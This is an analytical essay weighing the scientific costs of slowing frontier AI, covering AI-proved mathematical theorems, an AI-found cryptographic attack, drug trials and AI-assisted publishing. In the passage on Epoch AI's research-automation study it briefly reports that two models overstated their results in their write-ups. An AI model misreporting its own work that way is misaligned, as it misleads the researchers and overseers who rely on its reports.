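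Companies would also have to decide what to do with the computing power a ban would free up. Millidge thinks they would resist a selective ban less than a full halt, because they could still become very rich by selling AI for everything else. Aguirre expects a cap to push them towards smaller, better and more specialised models.

Neither outcome would guarantee more science. Aguirre says companies are pursuing a share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output by automating jobs. Science is a much smaller market, so companies might use most of the freed chips to automate office work. Companies that could no longer promise self-improving AI might also attract less investment, and then some of the chips Millidge hopes to redirect would never be built.

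Safer scientific AI has attracted little money so far. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. Anthropic raised about 2,000 times as much by selling shares in November 2026. LawZero (2025) later announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on Scientist AI, which it hopes will help with drug discovery. LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia.

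Governments could pay for some of the research. Aguirre proposes a national programme for AI in science, run by the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Governments could also require companies to reserve some of the freed computing for researchers. If they did neither, a selective ban could still make AI safer, but biologists might get no more computing than they have now.

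## How far AI mathematics depends on the newest general models

Mathematicians can test an idea without a laboratory, patients or a regulator's permission, so a better model can lead to new results within days. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 September, the company announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). By 21 September, the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. If OpenAI had started training it three months later, most of those results would probably have come about three months later.

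Formal proof removes another source of delay. Referees can spend a year or more on a long proof, but volunteers checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a day. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

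1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

These checks apply only to the code, and a company may also publish a written argument that differs from it. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate,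 while people had retracted several without one.

### The main results of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes below n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge worked on it with Anthropic's Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he says that he combined two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

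The results OpenAI released on 6 October needed much less human guidance. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The results included new algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Both take slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the size of the input. Most experts had believed that n log n was the limit for multiplication, the mathematician David Harvey wrote in an October note on the algorithm.

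In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a large body of data using exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. The startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that was not public, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

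Later that month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes them as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention".

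| Result | AI system | What people did | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased Anthropic model | Alpöge guided it for months | Lean, with independent checks within a day |
| OpenAI's October release | Unreleased OpenAI model | Chose the problems and usually wrote one prompt | Lean for many of the results |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Unreleased Anthropic model in a startup's research system | Built the system and studied the proof | Lean and human experts |
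| Minimum spanning tree | GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November | Verified, simplified and clarified the AI's ideas | The three authors |

All four rows involve frontier models from general AI companies, and none involves a prover built only for mathematics. Specialised provers have had smaller successes. The Lean project's list of milestones includes AxiomProver, which solved 8 of the 12 problems in the notoriously hard Putnam contest for undergraduates, and a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

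Mathematics may not need general models. Companies have spent far more on them than on specialised provers, and nobody knows what a specialised prover could do with the same budget. Alpöge's proof seems to draw on a huge range of modern number theory, but a model could learn that without learning biology or how to run a business.

### If governments had frozen AI a year earlier

If governments had stopped companies from building more capable general models in November 2025, they would almost certainly have delayed the autumn results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first time a language model resolved a fairly famous open problem to 20 May 2026, and even that result came from a newer model. The problem was a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model,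 according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

The delay might have been about as long as the freeze. It could have been shorter if people had found the proofs themselves or got more out of older models. Alessandro Masullo had spent years working on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, though readers quickly found problems in his 940-page draft. The delay could also have been longer, because results build on one another. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so a delay at one company might have delayed the other.

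A slowdown at one company alone would have mattered less. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Mathematicians had sought such a proof since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later that day. If either company had stopped work, the other would still have proved the theorem.

The effect also depends on the type of slowdown. If companies had only kept new models off the market, three of the four rows in the table could have stayed the same, because only the spanning tree algorithm came from a model that outsiders could use. Amodei's waiting period would not have delayed the October results once the model was trained, but the stricter version that allows only safety testing would have delayed them by 10 to 90 days.

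### What existing models could still produce

A freeze starting now would do less harm than one in November 2025 would have done, because mathematicians would keep much stronger models. They have also barely begun to use these models. Even if OpenAI's model spent as long on each failed problem as on its average success, about three hours of computing, the total would be only about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups.

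About 3,600 of the 4,000 problems may have remained unsolved. If longer runs and repeated attempts solved one in twenty of those, mathematicians would have another 180 results without a new model. That rate is a guess, and it would fall as the easier problems ran out.

Better research systems could help too. The model behind the Aaronson–Ambainis proof worked into a third day, and Claude probably got much further with months of guidance from Alpöge than it would have from a single prompt. Engineers could keep improving such systems during a freeze on new models, unless the rules also restricted that work. A mathematician who can tell which partial results look promising might achieve more with an old model than a novice could with a new one.

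There must be a limit to how far more computing and a better research system can make up for an older model, since nobody expects GPT-4 to prove the Riemann hypothesis however long it runs. The best test would be to give OpenAI's 4,000 problems to a model from late 2025, with as much computing and as good a research system as it could use. If it solved most of the 372, the freeze would have done little harm to mathematics, but if it solved only a few, the newest models would be much harder to replace.

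Forecasts are a poor substitute for such a test. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in about 2035. Because they did not foresee what the next model would do, they cannot say with much confidence what science would lose without it.

### Research without a clear test of success

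Results in mathematics also give an exaggerated picture of what AI can do for research in general. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had cut the cost of training by 20%, the models' methods would have cut it by 3% and 0.4%.

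Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, a mistake that no program like Lean could have caught. Two newer models did better in Epoch's test but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their improvement is weak evidence that they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

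Together, the two studies cover only two questions and one training method, and neither tested the unreleased models that produced the autumn's theorems. But they suggest that AI's success in mathematics depends heavily on having a precise question and a reliable way to check the answer. Where scientists lack these, slowing AI might delay progress less than the mathematical results imply, at least in the near term. An opponent of a slowdown could reply that this lack is exactly why science needs stronger models.

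The ease of checking proofs also connects mathematics to the fear that AI will improve itself. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI. Epoch's result is some evidence against this, because developers can measure how well a training method works and the models still did badly. But each measurement takes an expensive experiment, so testing a training method is much slower than checking a proof in Lean.

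### What a late theorem costs

The new algorithms are the results most likely to have practical uses, but their immediate value is small. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the running time of the October Fourier transform as roughly n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, the standard method takes about 30 billion steps, and the new one would save less than one step even if it had no extra overhead.

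OpenAI improved on this in November. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that the company proved that about n × √(log n) operations are enough in the standard mathematical model, and that no method can do better. For a billion numbers, that is less than a fifth of the usual count, before overhead. A gain of that size could matter if engineers can keep the overhead low, because computers use the Fourier transform constantly in sound, imaging and communications. So a year's delay could in principle do harm, but the harm would start only once someone had a version that ran faster on real machines.

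The spanning tree algorithm probably changes even less in practice. The best earlier method without random choices took at most about four times as long on any network that could exist, and a method that makes random choices was already as fast as the new one.

For most of the other theorems, the benefit is knowledge. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon (2026) that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model the weather or climate, because engineers already know well what their simulations can and cannot do. Mathematicians had already worked out hundreds of consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true. AI had also proved a weaker version before the full proof, and Aaronson says that version has most of the same implications for number theory. Delaying the full proof would have postponed certainty about those consequences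 and access to any new ideas the proof contains.

Those ideas may be more valuable than the theorem. Aaronson expects that if people understood the clever ideas in all of OpenAI's October papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. Nobody can estimate the value of uses that no one has thought of yet. Postponing them is a real harm of slowing AI, but the extent of the harm depends on both how quickly AI produces proofs and how quickly people understand them.

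### HAWK

A sudden result can do more damage in cryptography than in any other part of mathematics. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate to become an American standard. Digital signatures let a computer confirm who sent a message or a software update. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding a serious weakness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found one in 60 hours for about $100,000, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

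The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles the work an attacker must do, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Fast AI progress probably helped in this case. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its failure undid the designers' work but did the public almost no harm. If AI had developed more slowly, the United States might have adopted HAWK and companies might have built it into their products before anyone found the flaw.

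If an AI model found an attack on a signature scheme already in wide use, companies and governments would need years to replace the scheme everywhere, and an attacker with a similar model might need only days to find the same weakness. Slower AI progress would give companies and governments more time to switch to stronger methods, provided that attackers' models also improved more slowly.

### Can mathematicians keep up?

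People can now get proofs from AI much faster than they can understand them. The mathematician Dana Moshkovitz spent much of her career working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. Her husband, Aaronson, published her first reaction to OpenAI's proof. She found the paper impossible to read without AI's help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". Hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when the October papers came out.

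In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results announced on 20 November by how well people understood them. One had a readable proof, and another had a paper that people could follow in outline but still needed work. The Riemann hypothesis came last, with a proof only in Lean code. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably take years to explain that proof in their own terms.

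Because of this backlog, a slowdown that starts now would do less harm. If specialists could fully absorb 50 major AI proofs a year, OpenAI's 372 groups of results would occupy them for more than seven years. Most of the next few hundred could come a year late and still arrive before anyone had time to study them. Specialists would study an especially important proof first, so delaying it would matter more.

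Better models might also shorten the queue by writing clearer proofs. The wait isn't always long. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had gone through and understood the proof within weeks, and Khanna and his colleagues simplified their algorithm before they posted it. Mathematicians who work with a model can do some of the explaining as they work.

Tao raised a different worry five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. He warned that a mostly AI-generated proof could appear in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Mathematicians often develop new methods while working on a famous problem, and they have less reason to work on it once a machine has solved it. If he is right, some theorems could be worth more to mathematics when proved later by people who understand them.

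*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before the October release, so the figure might be higher now. The survey averaged fewer than five respondents per institution, so the sample may not represent young mathematicians as a whole.

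The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson, who supports pacing AI for safety, rejects this argument. He says that open problems belong to anyone who wants to solve them, and that mathematicians' career interests aren't the same as the public interest. He is right that a threatened career is a weak reason to withhold a theorem. But the public also has an interest in keeping enough trained people to understand what AI produces, and a field that loses most of its young researchers will take longer to understand it.

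Universities could address part of this problem without slowing AI. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants mathematicians to receive academic credit for original explanations, as they now do for proving open problems. That would give young researchers a reason to work through the backlog.

Mathematicians would also need access to good models. In the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, an international group of mathematicians warned against dependence on closed systems and expensive computing, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Slowing the development of AI capabilities would let mathematicians outside AI companies catch up with those inside, but delaying only the release of new models would leave them further behind.

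## What limits discovery in medicine and the laboratory sciences

Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, but a biologist testing whether a new drug shrinks tumours has to wait for results in cells grown in a dish, then in mice, and finally in patients. If this waiting is what holds medicine back, slowing AI would harm patients less than supporters of speed assume, but the harm would be greater if medicine mainly lacks good ideas.

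### A century of biology in ten years

The most detailed optimistic account is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That period begins only when someone builds what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and able to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A slowdown would therefore delay the start of the period.

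Amodei expects such AI to do a biologist's entire job, including choosing experiments, directing robots or human staff, and inventing new ways to measure things. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often.

His main evidence is that talent seems scarce. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

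Hindsight makes the CRISPR example look stronger than it is. We remember the neglected idea that mattered and forget the many similar ones that would have produced nothing useful. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have recognized CRISPR's importance, or might have needed years of experiments to distinguish it from the other ideas.

Amodei lists several limits on what intelligence can achieve:

- Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
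- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much until someone builds a bigger accelerator.
- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws and habits slow the use of new inventions.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Because of these limits, he expects AI to speed up progress about ten times, and he is very sceptical that it could deliver a century of progress in one year. He thinks AI will gradually find ways round some of the limits, for example by learning from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from animals.

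His forecast for cancer is bolder than the rest. He thinks AI could cut both cases and deaths by 95% or more, and notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century and by 95% in about 148 years. A tenfold speed-up would shorten the 148 years to nearly 15, so his cancer forecast requires more progress than the compressed century he predicts for biology in general.

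### When one stage gets ten times faster

A simple calculation shows how much a slow stage matters. Suppose that discovering a drug takes three years and testing it in people takes seven. These figures are invented, and real drugs vary widely. The total time is then

years to reach patients = 3/d + 7/t,

where d is how many times faster discovery becomes and t is how many times faster trials become.

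| Discovery | Trials | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 10 years | None |
| 10 times faster | As now | 7.3 years | 1.4 times |
| Instant | As now | 7 years | 1.4 times |
| As now | Twice as fast | 6.5 years | 1.5 times |
| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 5 years | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 3.8 years | 2.6 times |
| 10 times faster | 7 times faster | 1.3 years | 7.7 times |

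Halving the length of clinical trials helps more than making discovery ten times faster. Patients would still wait seven years for a drug even if a machine found it instantly.

By the same figures, if the AI that speeds up discovery arrived a year late, patients would still wait most of a year longer for the drug. Researchers could do a third of the work in the old way before the AI arrived, so the drug would reach patients after 8.2 years instead of 7.3.

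Slow trials limit how much time AI can save. Slowing AI could delay this drug by at most 2.7 years, the most that faster discovery would have saved, because people could still find it by the old method. The delay has no such limit for a drug that people could never find without better AI.

The calculation also assumes that every drug can start its trials at once. If trials have room for only 100 new candidates a year and ten of those succeed, AI that proposes 1,000 candidates will not by itself produce any more treatments. But if AI chose better candidates and 20 of the 100 succeeded, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same trials. The harm from delaying a stronger model would then depend on how much better it was at choosing drugs that work.

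### Could trials take one year?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge study to tell its effect from chance. A drug twice as effective needs only about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for the transformation he predicts.

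Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to test it. Teslo expects AI to design better drugs. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials now succeed. But hospitals still have to recruit patients, and doctors still have to wait to see what happens to them.

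Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is a good test of her argument because researchers can already predict which drugs will work. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and they respond to drugs in similar ways. In the last and largest phase of trials, 84% of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two new osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development, which suggests that being able to choose good candidates isn't enough to make companies compete to develop them.

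Trials of drugs to prevent fractures are too expensive. Fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk, so a company typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants to show that its drug prevents them. It follows them for three to five years and spends between $500 million and $1 billion. A much more effective drug would need a smaller trial, as Amodei says, but its maker would still have to wait for enough people to break bones. For a drug against ageing, the wait could last decades.

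Long trials also discourage investment in treatments for some diseases. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found 112% more private investment in blood cancers than in solid tumours. Regulators usually let companies test drugs for blood cancers against an early sign of benefit instead of waiting for survival figures. The study estimated that reaching the market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI made discovery cheap while trials stayed slow, companies would probably put even more of their effort into diseases for which they can test treatments quickly.

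One reader replied to Teslo's essay on the website of its publisher, Asimov Press, that today's slow trials have little bearing on a future in which AI delivers a century of science within a decade. The reader pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann discovered no drugs but helped create the computers that later made many drug discoveries possible. An AI could likewise invent a new way of testing drugs. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that trials will always take seven years, but it gives no reason to think they will take one year soon.

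### What governments could change without better AI

Amodei accepts that faster science would strain the present system. In his 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and warns that a flood of new candidates could jam it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before they accepted AI methods in place of slower tests. He suggests several uses:

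- predicting how the body will absorb and respond to a drug, and which doses to try
- predicting whether a drug is poisonous, so that companies need fewer animal tests
- building a comparison group from existing patient data, so that trials need fewer volunteers
- finding surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predict whether a patient will benefit.

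He would also give regulators more flexible ways to approve treatments that work unusually well.

Surrogate endpoints could save the most time in slow diseases, but choosing the wrong one can kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that the drugs increased deaths compared with a placebo. An AI model trained on data from the same patients might well have predicted the same benefit.

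Institutions can also be slow to accept a good surrogate. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted in osteoporosis trials. She says the obstacles were institutional rather than scientific. Companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would help every competitor, and the approval process was long and unclear.

Teslo would start with the small early trials, which teach researchers how a drug behaves in people. In Australia, most of these can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the organisers notify the regulator. American researchers usually need to apply to the national regulator as well. People in the industry told her informally that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. Early trials also provide the human data that developers need to train AI models to predict what will work in humans.

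A government could adopt most of these measures while it was slowing frontier AI. In the invented example, if existing AI doubled the speed of discovery and reform halved the length of trials, a drug would reach patients in five years. With discovery ten times faster and no reform, it would take 7.3 years. Patients would do best with both reform and the faster discovery, so they would still lose something from the delay in AI, but a government could more than make up for it through reform.

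### A patient who wants AI slowed

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who works on AI, has more reason than most people to hope for a quick cure. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she explains that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother has the same mutation and developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson wrote the essay at 35, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries. Amodei mentored her when she was a student, and they both dreamed of using AI to detect cancer.

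Pierson nevertheless hoped that OpenAI's next major model would disappoint. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon enough to help her. AI does best where it can practise endlessly and check its results immediately, whereas cancer researchers have limited data and can't experiment freely on patients. Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised also expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies.

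She thinks scientists could do much more with the AI they already have. Her students, who used to write code to analyze medical data, now describe what they want in plain English. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, has not yet transformed drug development, although its creators won a Nobel Prize for it.

Pierson's other reason is that society isn't ready for such rapid change, and her example shows how scientists can lose tools when a company rushes. Anthropic feared that people might use its Fable 5 model to make biological weapons, so when it released the model, it temporarily blocked most basic questions about biology. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A few days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. The company has since released newer Fable models, so the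 loss was temporary. But if Anthropic had perfected its safeguards before the release, cancer researchers might have had a usable model from the first day.

Patients whose cancer has already spread have less time to wait, so Pierson's choice can't settle the question for them. But her essay shows that people can have a great deal to gain from a cure and still want AI slowed, and that their view depends largely on how likely they think the cure is.

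### Would superintelligence cure cancer?

*AI vs Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) examines the promise that AI would cure cancer. Emilia Javorsky is a physician who lost her father to cancer, and she works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said the survival rate for her father's cancer had barely changed in more than a decade.

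Javorsky argues that medicine isn't short of intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, yet the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. There are already more trained scientists than laboratories can support. More than 90% of the drugs that look promising in mice fail in people, and she doubts that a model could close that gap without much better human data.

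She also thinks people draw the wrong lesson from recent successes. Researchers could test a COVID-19 vaccine quickly because symptoms appear within about ten days of infection, while a cancer trial may need to follow patients for five or six years. The vaccine makers could also build on a decade of work on mRNA. AlphaFold was trained on a public database of protein structures that scientists had spent decades compiling. No comparable database exists for cancer, and Javorsky would like governments to pay for one modeled on UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years.

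Her point about data is convincing, but two of her other arguments are weaker. Rapid growth in medical papers isn't the same as growth in intelligence, and Amodei's case rests on a few exceptional discoveries, not on the number of publications. She also says that computers covering the Earth could not simulate one minute of a human body. That may be true, but AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how its atoms move, and a useful model of cancer could take similar shortcuts.

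Finally, Javorsky puts spending on the race to superintelligence at more than $540 billion in 2026, about 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute. But little of this money would reach cancer research unless governments stepped in, and the same is true of the computing power that a selective ban would free up.

In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, agrees with much, but not all, of Javorsky's essay. He particularly likes her attack on the belief that technology can solve such problems by itself.

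Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, became cautiously optimistic after reporting on AI in science, partly because AI is good at finding patterns in scans. Nearly everyone with breast cancer that has not spread survives for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to other parts of the body. Earlier detection could therefore save many lives, though this comparison exaggerates how many, because a patient diagnosed two years sooner will live two years longer after the diagnosis even if treatment does nothing.

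A better measure is how many cancers appear between screenings, because these are often the ones doctors missed. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, adding AI to breast screening reduced these cancers by 12%. The hospitals used specialised software for reading mammograms, so slowing frontier AI development would not have delayed this benefit.

Demsas debated the question with her colleague Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform the world. Like Pierson, though, Piper doubts that AI will do as well in cancer research as in fields where results are easy to verify.

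Even a cure might not reach the people who need it. Amodei says people generally use a medicine once companies develop it. Demsas's notes for the debate give hepatitis C as an exception. Drugs can cure about 95% of people who take them for the disease, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. Those patients need insurance, testing and a doctor more than they need a new discovery.

A guaranteed cure would not settle the wider argument either. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people mainly fear losing their purpose and control over their own lives. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% worried that AI would take people's jobs. Teslo considers curing disease a noble goal, but not worth most people permanently losing their place in society.

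### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the results of drugs that AI had helped to discover. Of the 24 that had finished the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 (88%) had succeeded, well above the usual 40% to 65%. Of the ten that had finished the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four had succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

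These results suggest that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, but has not yet helped much in working out which biological process to target. The sample is too small to be confident of this, since four successes in ten would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 12% and 74%. Companies also decide for themselves which drugs to call AI-discovered.

The best-known success since then is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe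 out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less.

This is promising because the disease normally only gets worse. But with so few patients, the ranges of uncertainty for the two groups overlapped, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug keeps people alive. Settling both questions will take larger and longer trials, and a better language model can't make patients' lungs deteriorate or recover faster.

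Other candidates have failed. The company Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and picked REC-994 as a treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug in May 2025, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

Insilico and Recursion both relied on specialised systems they had built for drug discovery, so slower progress in general models would have done little to delay either drug. The results can't show what a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would contribute, because any drug it helped to find this year is years away from a result in patients.

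### More papers without more progress

So far, AI's clearest measured effect on science is that researchers write more. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They estimated from the wording when each author began writing with AI, then compared those authors' output with that of similar researchers who had not. Output rose by about a third among AI users on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, and by more than half among those on bioRxiv, which covers biology.

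*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao et al., 2026) covers a longer period and all kinds of AI. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics.

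The difference in output probably overstates how much AI raises a scientist's output, since ambitious and well-funded researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is small, and most of the papers predate today's AI agents. But Kusumegi and colleagues also found that researchers who used language models drew on a more diverse set of earlier work.

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor fear that all this extra writing could do harm. They note that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by the available measures, progress stayed constant or even slowed. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970 were from the previous 20 years, compared with only half in 2015.

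They describe several ways in which AI could widen the gap between papers and progress:

- **Attention.** A scientist can read only so much. If a field's output doubles and a researcher still reads 200 papers a year, each new paper has half as good a chance of being among them. Readers then fall back on work that is already famous, and original ideas are more likely to go unnoticed.
- **Errors.** It is easier to use AI than to notice when it has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor found that mistakes in machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A separate review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no tool that doctors could use.
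- **Bad theories that predict well.** Astronomers once predicted the planets' positions accurately while believing that everything circled the Earth. They kept adding corrections to a false theory. Researchers have since trained an AI model on ten million orbits, and it learned to predict them without learning the law of gravity.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the push for more output to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth asks why the toll booth is there. Part of the answer is that universities reward scientists for publishing often, so a tool that makes writing easier makes this habit worse.

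The preprint server arXiv reached a limit of this kind in 2026. On 1 October it restricted each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. The cap doesn't affect most researchers, so it could do little about a rise that came from many people each writing slightly more.

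These figures are good evidence that output is growing faster than moderators can comfortably check it, but much weaker evidence that science is slowing down. Some of the additional papers may be excellent, and even many poor ones would do little harm if scientists could filter them out. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that AI tools can already look for errors in papers, and they would like developers to build more.

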